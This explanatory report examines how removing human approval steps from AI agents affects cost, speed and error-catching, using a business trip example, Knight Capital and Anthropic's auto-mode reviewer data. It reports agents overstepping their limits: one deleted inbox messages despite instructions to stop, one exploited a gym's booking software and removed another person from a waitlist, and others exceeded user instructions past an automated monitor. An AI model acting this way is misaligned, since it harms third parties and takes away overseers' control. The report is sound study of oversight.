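# Handing Routine Decisions to Automated Agents: Fewer Human Decision Points and the Risks of Opaque Routing

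## Decision points, delegation and routing

Much office and household work consists of small choices, such as which supplier to use, whether to approve an expense, or what time to propose for a meeting. People and firms now hand some of these choices to AI agents, programs that use a language model to take a series of actions (searching websites, filling in forms, paying) towards a goal a user sets. This saves time and attention, but the user may not know what the agent chose, why it did so, or whose interests the choice served.

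People are delegating more tasks to agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users delegated a task in 27% of interactions with its coding agent in January 2025 and in 39% that August (cited in Mittal, Neville and colleagues, *Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026). Outside programming, the tasks are mostly mundane. In August 2026, the Indian Express reported on a study of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Early users had the agent research and edit documents, search for products and manage account settings, and more than half of those requests were for personal use.

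### A work trip for three people

Ruth works for a small engineering firm in Manchester. She has to get herself and two colleagues, Owen and Piotr, to a two-day meeting with a client in Lisbon. If she arranges the trip by hand, she runs into at least five moments at which everything waits for her:

1. **Dates.** All three travellers have to be free, and the client has to agree.
2. **Flights.** The cheapest one leaves at six in the morning. A later one costs £60 more per person.
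3. **Hotel.** One is near the client and non-refundable, another is near the airport and refundable.
4. **Payment.** The money comes from the firm's card, and Ruth has to accept the total.
5. **Invitations.** The calendar entries go to her colleagues and also to the client, who learns from them who is coming.

A *decision point* is a moment when a person must choose or approve something before a process can continue. Some travel assistants leave nearly all of these points in place. For The Business Times' *Last to board*, published in September 2026, a reporter tried to have Tara, the AI assistant of the Indian travel company Ixigo, arrange a work trip to Mumbai. Tara offered flights a week too early, then told the reporter to pick the flight, enter personal details, choose seats and pay. It showed hotels only after that, and they required a separate payment. Rajnish Kumar, Ixigo's co-chief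 executive, said travellers still want to review and approve the key decisions.

Now suppose Ruth asks an agent, in one sentence, to get the three of them to Lisbon in March for under £2,000. The agent reads the calendars, chooses dates, compares flights and hotels, and proposes a package for £1,840. Ruth presses "approve", and the agent pays and sends the invitations. The flight part of this already exists. *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes an agent that found a flight, then booked and paid for it after the customer had confirmed the flight and the fare in a chat. Mastercard's system tied the payment to that confirmation, so the payment would have failed if the details had differed, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval.

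In the last version, no one approves the trip before it is booked. The client emails to propose a meeting, the agent books the trip, and Ruth finds out when the confirmation reaches her inbox. She must have given the agent this authority earlier, perhaps months before and with another trip in mind.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the trip with one approval, Ruth is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it gets stuck or needs her to sign off on something consequential. In the trip with no approvals, she is roughly an observer, who can read the agent's activity log and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise steer it. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The same model with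 the same tools could run either version of Ruth's trip.

In all three versions, a person or an agent settles the same five matters, including the choice of hotel. The versions differ in whether the process stops for Ruth's input and, if it does, how many of the matters she can decide separately. With a single approval, she must accept or refuse the whole package, so she can't accept the early flight but refuse the non-refundable room.

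### Delegation, standing rules, routing and visibility

*Delegation* means giving another party the authority to make a choice and act on it. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here Ruth or, ultimately, the firm. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) separates authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. Ruth could give an agent authority over only the hotel and let it work unsupervised, or give it authority over the whole trip but have it check with her at every step.

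Ruth can also set a *standing rule*, an instruction given in advance that covers a whole class of later actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses three kinds, "allow", "ask" and "never". Ruth might allow hotels under £150 a night, require the agent to ask before any non-refundable purchase, and never let it write to the client. An "ask" rule keeps the decision point, so Ruth still decides each time, while the other two settle the decision in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules rather than every action under them.

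A standing rule also needs something to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the agent enforced her instruction.

*Routing* is the choice of which model, supplier, venue or agent will handle a request. Ruth's trip involves several such choices that she never thinks of as part of it. The agent picks a booking site, the site picks which hotels to list first, and the company that runs the agent may pick which of its language models handles her message. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) traces the long history of routing inside AI systems to "mixture of experts" designs, in which a routing module selects which of several specialised sub-systems will process a given input.

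The choice of system can matter a good deal to the person making a request. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, published in November 2026, a writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún on set dates. After 21 minutes, it found a fare of $767. The writer then gave the same requirements to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Meta's Muse agent also found the lower fare. This was one writer's test of one route, and fares change, but a traveller who had used only the Gemini agent would have seen a plausible fare and no sign of a cheaper one.

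That traveller lacked *visibility*, the principal's ability to see what the agent chose, what the options were, and what criterion it used. A complete log does not guarantee visibility. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes the full history of an agent's behaviour from the part the principal may see. The agent's log may list eleven hotels it rejected, while Ruth's confirmation email names only the one it booked. Routing is *opaque* when the user cannot see the choice, its criterion or the interests behind it.

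### Recommendation and fixed automation

Two arrangements resemble delegation but differ from it in who exercises judgement. In a *recommendation*, the person still chooses, as when an agent ranks three hotels and Ruth books one. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which the same agent has one setting for advice and another for delegation. On "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes for the user to apply. On "approve", the agent makes the changes and runs the commands itself, but needs the user's confirmation before it submits a computation or alters anything outside the user's project folders.

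The line is less firm than those settings make it look. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager gives final approval. Ruth's "approve" button gives her formal authority over the choice of hotel, but if the agent showed her only one hotel out of twelve, she had little real authority over it.

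*Fixed automation* leaves nothing to judgement. An expenses system that forwards every receipt to the finance department does the same thing each time, and whoever configured it made the only decision. A request in ordinary language, by contrast, leaves most things open for the agent to decide. Mittal and colleagues call this discretion unavoidable, because the agent has to interpret the task, plan it, choose the actions and decide how to report back. Even a rule that sounds mechanical can require judgement. For example, "Book the cheapest direct flight" does not specify whether the price includes a suitcase.

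### Responsibility, accountability and legal liability

Suppose the agent books the right hotel for the wrong week at a non-refundable rate, and £540 is lost. Three parties can each bear a different consequence.

*Responsibility* is the job of getting the matter right. The agent was supposed to match the dates, and Owen had promised to look over the calendars. *Accountability* is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Ruth has to tell her director what happened, and the loss comes out of her budget, though she never saw the dates. *Legal liability* is an obligation enforceable in court or under a contract. The firm must pay the hotel if the booking counts as the firm's own.

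Writers on delegation disagree about what passes to the agent along with a task. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right for account holders to let software use their online accounts. It calls this right "identity-preserving", meaning that the agent represents the account holder but does not replace her as the contracting party. Delegation, as used here, requires only that authority passes to the agent. This leaves open where accountability lies, a pressing question if the agent is a program that can neither lose its job nor repay £540.

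### Where the ideas come from

In *Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead attacked the copy-book advice that people should cultivate the habit of thinking about what they are doing. He wrote that civilization advances by extending the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking ...". He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are few, need fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments. Hales, in *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024), counts the remark about civilization among the book's most widely quoted and interprets it as foretelling the rise of automation.

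Whitehead was writing about notation. Anyone who writes x + y = y + x can swap the terms by eye instead of working through a long sentence about the order in which two numbers are added. A rule like that gives the same result whoever applies it, and it has no interests of its own, so his example is closer to fixed automation than to an agent that chooses a hotel.

Software designers took up the question of delegating judgement in the 1990s. In *Delegating to software agents*, Lewis and Milewski (1997) contrasted the familiar use of a computer as a tool for performing a task with entrusting the task to a system, then monitoring and evaluating its performance. They considered this a dramatic change because people find delegation difficult and often avoid it even with other people, and they advised designers to draw on management science and organisational psychology.

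A year later, Castelfranchi and Falcone gave a formal account in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They argued that the notion of an agent depends on acting "on behalf of" someone, so a theory of agents first needs a theory of delegation. They set out the model again in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999). One party, A, delegates when it needs or likes an action of another party, B, and includes that action in its own plan. A delegates a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the result it should bring about. A can specify one part more fully than the other. In "close" delegation, A spells out the action and B merely executes it, while in "open" delegation, A may name only the result and B has to find the means.

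Falcone and Castelfranchi note that in open delegation, whoever delegates a result necessarily delegates the search for a plan, and sometimes the choice between alternatives. When Ruth asks for a trip to Lisbon, she also hands over the choice of booking site, even if she hasn't thought about it. Checking the work is a separate task, which the delegator can keep, leave to the agent, give to a third party, or drop. The agent gains autonomy when the delegator gives up the checking or leaves it to the agent.

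The theory also covers a helper that does more than its principal asked, or does it differently, and the conflicts that arise when the principal hasn't authorized this. The Indian Express reported a recent example in which an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed another person from the list. This report uses *overreach* to mean an action by an agent that goes beyond what its principal asked for.

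Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately left out agents with their own goals. Such agents were already central to economists' "principal-agent problem", in which the party doing the work has different motives from the party that assigned it and may withhold information. A booking agent whose maker earns a commission from one hotel chain raises this problem even if the software itself has no motives.

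### The argument for removing routine decision points

The case for letting agents take over small decisions has five premises.

1. Decision points cost time and attention.
2. Many routine decision points protect little.
3. Standing rules and automated agents can settle these decisions at least as well as the person would.
4. People can tell where that holds and where it does not.
5. People can see an agent's errors and conflicts of interest, correct them, and find someone who answers for them.

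The conclusion is that routine decision points should go.

A routine decision here is one that recurs in much the same form, such as choosing a hotel for a firm that sends people to Lisbon every month. If "routine" meant "harmless to get wrong", the argument's second premise would be true by definition. With the definition used here, whether a pause before a routine decision protects anything is a question of fact. It depends on how often the pause changes what happens and how much the change is worth.

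The third premise compares the agent with Ruth as she actually decides, at the end of an afternoon with other work waiting. It may hold for some of her five decisions but not others. An agent could be better than she is at comparing fares and worse at knowing that the client would take offence at an invitation from a machine. The argument therefore needs the fourth premise, which concerns Ruth's knowledge of the agent. She has to sort the decisions correctly before she delegates any, and trust the agent on each about as much as it deserves.

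The fifth premise deals with two kinds of problem that get past the other four. One is an error, such as a booking for the wrong week, which comes to light sooner or later when someone arrives at a hotel that has no room for them. The other is a steady preference, such as favoring the chain that pays commission. No such event exposes it, because every booking is valid and every room is acceptable, but the firm pays a little more each time.

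## What removing a decision point saves, and what the pause was worth

Decision points take time and attention, and the argument for handing over routine decisions starts there. But removing them can save less than it seems to, and some pauses are worth more than the time and attention they take.

### Transaction costs and the effort of deciding

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs beyond the price of the goods, and that these costs, which economists call *transaction costs*, help explain why firms exist. A company that needs translations every week may employ a translator because finding and hiring a freelancer each time is too much trouble. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, lists the activities that create these costs: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts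 and monitoring compliance. The hour Ruth spends comparing hotels for her trip to Lisbon is a transaction cost, although it doesn't appear on an invoice.

Ruth spends some of that hour searching and reading, and some making up her mind. The computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote about the effort of deciding in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* in the late 1990s, when engineers were building systems for micropayments, charges of a few cents or less for something like a single web page. He argued that micropayments would fail even if the payment system cost nothing to run, because the customer has to decide whether each one is worth it. Suppose an article costs 2p and Ruth needs ten seconds to decide whether she wants it. If her time is worth £18 an hour, the decision costs her 5p, more than twice the price of the article.

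Szabo traced this effort to three sources. Customers don't know how much money they will have, or need, later. They often can't observe the quality they care about, so a shopper who wants an apple that tastes good has to judge it by its colour. And even with perfect information, it takes work to weigh one purchase against everything else the money could buy. He thought this explained why people prefer flat fees to metered ones and don't study their electricity bills. A household could save a few dollars by calculating the ideal balance of gas and electric heating, but its members would earn the money faster by taking on extra work.

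An agent could take over much of this. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents either to make better decisions than they would alone, or to get similar or worse decisions with much less effort. An agent can request many quotes at once, and it can start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead because it is inexpensive to run. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to attempt things they would otherwise never start. A small firm that dislikes its accountant may stay for years because explaining its finances to a new one is tedious, and an agent could do the explaining. Even micropayments might become practical if one agent could pay another for a single article without asking anyone.

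Szabo doubted that "intelligent agents" would solve the problem. Someone other than the customer programs the agent, so she has to find out whether it serves her or the seller, and he thought this could be as hard as reading the full bill. She also has to tell the agent what she wants. This is easier now that she can describe her wishes in ordinary sentences. But as Shahidi and colleagues point out, nobody can specify every situation an agent might face, and some preferences are much harder to convey than others. A person selling a house mostly trades price against speed. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and its resale value, and a small misunderstanding about any of these can spoil the choice.

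Removing a decision point therefore replaces the work of deciding with the work of instructing the agent and checking on it. This saves a lot of work for a house seller, or for Ruth when she wants the cheapest direct flight on a fixed date, but it may save none for a house buyer.

### Waiting for a person

A decision point also makes the machine wait. Suppose an agent has 40 minutes of work to do and stops 12 times for approval, and that each time five minutes pass before someone answers. The total time is

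T = m/s + n × w

where m is the machine's working time at its original speed, s is how many times faster it has become, n is the number of approvals and w is the wait for each one. The table gives the total in minutes.

| | 12 approvals | 2 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 | 50 |
| Ten times faster | 64 | 14 |

With 12 approvals, making the machine ten times faster cuts the job from 100 minutes to 64, a speedup of only 1.6 times, and even an infinitely fast machine would need an hour. With two approvals, the same improvement makes the job 3.6 times faster. In the 12-approval job, waiting for people rises from 60% of the total time to 94%. As agents get faster, the people who supervise them account for a larger share of the delay, so the pressure to remove approvals grows.

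The formula counts elapsed time, which includes more than the time Ruth spends on approvals. If she needs 20 seconds to read each request, 12 approvals take four minutes of her attention. For the other 56 minutes, requests sit unread while she does something else. This delay matters if the client is waiting for an answer, but hardly matters if the job runs overnight.

Ruth can also cut the waiting without giving up any decisions. If the agent asked its 12 questions all at once and she took ten minutes to answer them, the fast machine would finish in 14 minutes, as quickly as it does with two approvals. This works only when the later steps don't depend on the earlier answers. The agent could ask about the hotel and the seat together, for example, but only after someone has settled the dates.

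### Measured gains, and where the work piles up

Most of the evidence on output comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto-mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for others to review and merge.

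These users were not randomly assigned to auto mode. Programmers who already produce a lot, or whose work divides into many small, safe steps, may be more likely to switch it on, in which case some of the 25% difference would have existed without it. Anthropic also sells the product. Even at face value, the figure means each pull request took a fifth less time, whereas cutting 12 approvals to two halved the time in the example above. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure whether anyone needed the code.

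In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effects of AI coding tools from writing code through to releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. To estimate each tool's effect, they compared each developer who adopted it with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Developers who adopted all three made 180% more commits, which are recorded sets of changes to the code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, which are finished versions of a program.

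The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the drop. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. With only autocomplete and the supervised agents, commits rose by 140%, and most of that gain still does not carry through to releases.

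Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a "weak link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. From their estimate of how poorly one replaces the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), it follows that multiplying the earlier stage's output by A multiplies the next stage's output by

(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

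if human effort stays fixed. Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one: a 1% rise in the earlier stage's output initially raises the next stage's by θ%. Take θ to be 0.5, purely for illustration. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing to that. Real developers would move some of their effort from writing to reviewing, so the model exaggerates how hard the ceiling is, but a ceiling remains as long as people have to do part of the work.

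The same thing can happen when a firm removes approvals. Suppose Ruth's firm cuts the 12 approvals to two, but each now covers six times as much work and takes 25 minutes. The job then takes 54 minutes on the fast machine, down from 64, so the change saves ten minutes instead of the expected 50.

Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown in each since mid-2025, by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had yet to discover them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit might lie. The study measured successive generations of tools, so it does not isolate the effect of removing approvals, but it does give good reason to doubt that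 a gain at one step will carry through in full to the end of the process.

### What people hand over

Outside programming, researchers know more about what people delegate than about what they gain from it. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified the requests that 100,000 users made to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Calendar requests made up less than 1%.

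For shopping and travel, users asked the agent to look for options far more often than to buy or book one. A request could include several tasks, so the shares below overlap.

| Subject of the request | Included a search | Included a step towards buying or booking |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93% | 9.5% (booking) |
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% (booking) |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% (booking) |
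| Goods | 72% | 20% (adding to cart) |
| Services | 55% | 20% (purchase) |

These figures suggest that people like to keep the final decision, especially when it is expensive. Users let the agent book a restaurant table, which is usually free to cancel, more readily than a hotel room. But people search many times for every trip they take, so even someone who delegated all her bookings would send more search requests than booking requests. The product's design may also matter. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet runs on its own once started and lacks the approval gates that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive operations. Users of such an agent can most reliably keep a decision by leaving it out of the request.

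Yang and colleagues warn that their users were early adopters, probably more comfortable with technology than most people, and their sample excludes business accounts. They also warn against reading the figures as a measure of how much people automate. Someone may give the agent one piece of a task and do the rest by hand, and the data do not show the time this saves.

### What people use a pause for

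Some of the effort that Szabo treated as a burden is also how people find out what they want. He observed that customers often cannot state a preference until they see the options, even when they have encountered the same qualities elsewhere. Ruth may ask for the cheapest flight, then see that it leaves at six in the morning and realise she doesn't want to get up at three before meeting a client. An agent that books the flight before she sees the departure time follows her instruction but leaves her worse off.

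Users of Claude Code seem to use some of their pauses in this way. By Anthropic's count, they reject 3% of the agent's requests to take a particular action but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. A user may reject a plan because it contains a mistake or because reading it showed her that she had asked for the wrong thing, and the figures do not separate the two. The 3% rate could also mean that people have stopped reading the requests. Still, plan reviews evidently change what happens much more often than permission requests do, so removing one review could lose more than removing several requests.

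In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher (2026) say they think shopping has value apart from the things people buy. They cite psychological research in which the wait between choosing something and receiving it brought considerable happiness, sometimes more than the thing itself. People also express their values through purchases, such as fair-trade coffee, and a gift means more when the giver has put thought into it. In an experiment they describe, people booking travel deliberately went against their stated preferences after learning that someone could predict their choices. This is evidence that people value choosing for themselves, though in this case it left them with a trip they liked less.

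Bartholomew and Becher warn in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that an agent trained on someone's past purchases could become "a machine for freezing the self". They want every shopping agent to have an off button for purchases with personal, cultural or political significance, such as gifts and boycotts. They accept that much shopping is mundane, and that an agent could avoid biases that mislead human shoppers. Little of their argument applies to printer paper or a hotel near a client's office, but an agent could also freeze a business's habits. If Ruth has always picked the airport hotel because Owen had early flights home, an agent that learned from her bookings could keep choosing it long after Owen left the firm.

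Other people can benefit from the effort too. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a tailored cover letter used to take time to write, so an employer could treat it as a sign of interest. If an agent can write hundreds, each applicant saves an evening, but employers have to sort through many more letters and can no longer use them to judge who wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to replace the lost effort with other barriers, such as a charge for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already offers site owners a way to charge agents that collect their pages.

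### Stopping errors: Knight Capital

A pause can also stop a mistake before it takes effect. The worse the mistake, the less often the pause has to prevent one to be worthwhile. If an error takes ten hours to fix, a five-minute pause saves time overall as long as more than one in 120 pauses prevents such an error. When an error would be ruinous or impossible to undo, a pause can be worthwhile even if it almost never catches anything.

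Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had an automated router called SMARS that filled customers' orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the market. On August 1, 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), SMARS was processing 212 small customer orders when it began sending out millions of child orders. Over 45 minutes, it traded more than 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped it, the SEC reported, the firm had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of them.

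The cause was a small lapse. A technician installing new code missed one of the servers, and no second technician checked the work, Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case. The missed server still ran old code that Knight no longer meant to use. An internal system also sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router, Finance Magnates reported. Such emails are not decision points, because the process continues whether or not anyone reads them.

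Knight's loss supports adding a human check when a firm installs code, rather than asking people to approve each order. No one could have reviewed four million orders, and a broker that tried would have lost its customers. Installations are rare, so a second technician could have spent half an hour checking every server without slowing any trades.

### Limits and automatic halts

Once trading began, an automatic limit could have done what a person could not. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls for erroneous and duplicate orders, and for orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charge that it had broken the rule. Such a limit delays nothing until an order crosses it, and it works as well on the four-millionth order as on the first.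 If a pause is meant only to catch amounts that are plainly too large, a limit is better in nearly every respect.

But the old code at Knight had once included such a check. It counted the shares already traded and stopped the server from sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight moved the check to another part of the program in 2005 and, as Feldman notes, never retested the old code. Nothing drew attention to the fault for seven years. A firm that replaces an approval with a limit still needs someone to test the limit, even during long periods when it never triggers.

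Limits also stop only what someone has anticipated and can write as a rule. On Ruth's trip, a £2,000 cap would stop the agent from booking a suite for each of the three travellers, but it would allow a booking for the wrong week or the six o'clock flight that she would have rejected on sight. Anthropic, which made auto mode the default for many of its users, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

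## Whether human approval catches errors

The argument's second premise is that many routine decision points protect little. A pause for approval helps only if the person notices that an action is wrong and stops it, so its value depends on how often people do both.

Take again a five-minute pause and an error that needs ten hours to fix, and suppose one request in 60 contains such an error. Someone who catches every error spends five hours pausing for each ten hours saved, while someone who catches only one error in seven needs 420 pauses, or 35 hours, to save the same ten.

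### Why people miss errors

Suppose an agent handles all of the firm's bookings and invoices, and Ruth gets 300 approval requests a month, one of which is seriously wrong. Reading each request properly takes her 20 seconds, or 100 minutes a month. If she approves them all unread, she is still right 299 times, and she may not hear about the mistake for weeks. On most days, she gets the same results whether or not she reads the requests, and approving them unread is much quicker.

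*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many similar requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways programmers avoid it. Some confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, which takes work to set up and blocks some legitimate tasks. Others turn off all the requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer approval requests, then surveyed 115 more. How closely people examined the requests depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how rushed they were. The researchers therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

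People can also make mistakes on the first request of the day. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss it alongside anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. When the agent proposes a hotel, Ruth tends to check whether that hotel is acceptable, but she might have picked a different one if she had started from the map.

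Even an alert person may lack the information to judge. A programmer's agent usually asks permission to run a command, a typed instruction to the computer, whose text may reveal little about its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that proposes "make clean && make", a standard way to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a separate file in the project folder. It could delete only files that the computer can regenerate, or it could delete the program's source code and its entire history. The request looks the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help.

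Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being open to attacks that would do so. They counted problems with the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fell into both groups). People seldom report damage that an approval prompt prevented, so these numbers don't show how often approval works.

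Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects instead. Their system holds an agent's file changes in a separate area and lists the files the agent has added, altered or deleted. The user accepts or discards the changes at the end. The agent still needs permission beforehand for anything that can't be undone, such as reading a password. Ruth could use something similar for travel. She can judge little from a request to pay £540 to a hotel company, but she could spot a booking for the wrong week if she saw a draft itinerary with the dates next to the client's email.

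People also miss errors when they check carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others. The equivalent for Ruth would be confirming the hotel's address, rating and total price without ever opening the calendar.

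### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic published an experiment comparing people with its automated reviewer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

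The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 commands, the person and the automated check both blocked 137, only the automated check blocked 800, only the person blocked 6, and neither blocked 110. A firm that stopped a command whenever either one blocked it would have stopped 943. Adding the person would therefore raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and someone would have to answer every prompt.

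People also did worse than usual on the commands that the reviewer allowed, where a second check would have mattered. They caught 6 of these 116 commands, or 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. Whatever made these commands hard for the reviewer seems to have made them hard for people too.

This calculation assumes that people would review as well after an automated reviewer as they did without one. They might do worse because they would expect it to have caught anything serious, or better if it passed them only a few doubtful cases.

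The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the beginning. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, shorter sessions and more breaks would at best have brought the testers back to 17%.

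### How far the result carries

Anthropic published this result to support a change to its own product. A small bias could not explain a gap this wide, but the test conditions probably widened it.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they would lose nothing by approving the deletion of files. Paid testers may also mostly want to finish the session. Ruth would look more closely at a charge to her own firm's card. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

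The danger was also clear-cut, which leaves out the cases where a person can contribute most. Whether an action is wrong often depends on what the user meant, which the user knows best. In Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed far more than Anthropic had reported.

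A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100%. In Anthropic's earlier account, the false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. So the reviewer isn't blocking indiscriminately, at least on the kind of work Anthropic's staff do.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In Yan's study of 113 people without software backgrounds, those asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. The requests were in plain language, and overreach was common, with 7 of the 18 actions going beyond the task. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Ruth's monthly approval of a trip to Lisbon looks more like Yan's experiment than Anthropic's, because she reads one request, in English, about a trip she is going on. An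 accounts clerk who approves 60 invoices a day, each with a supplier code and an amount, is closer to Anthropic's testers.

Anthropic's two accounts also use different standards of comparison. The August announcement compares auto mode with how people typically click through prompts. Anthropic concedes in the earlier account that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Both can be true, and which one applies to a firm depends on how carefully its own approvers check actions, which few firms have measured.

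### Approvals in everyday use

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, and Anthropic suggests that many approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if bad requests are rare, users would approve nearly every prompt whether or not they read it. If one request in 300 were bad, a user who caught every bad request would approve 99.7% of prompts, and a user who read nothing would approve 100%.

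By contrast, the same users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people review whole plans better than single steps. Users see a plan once, in ordinary sentences, before the agent has done the work, and it covers things they have opinions about. With permission prompts, users have to approve one technical step at a time while the work is interrupted.

But people may reject a safe plan or approve one with a harmful step that its wording doesn't reveal. "Remove the old build files and recompile" describes what the agent would do in both of Wu and colleagues' folders. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If a firm replaces 12 prompts with one plan review, its reviewers will probably think more about whether the task is right, but the firm will still need another way to catch a harmful command.

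According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point removed human decision points by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Without an automated reviewer, these sessions would realistically have no review.

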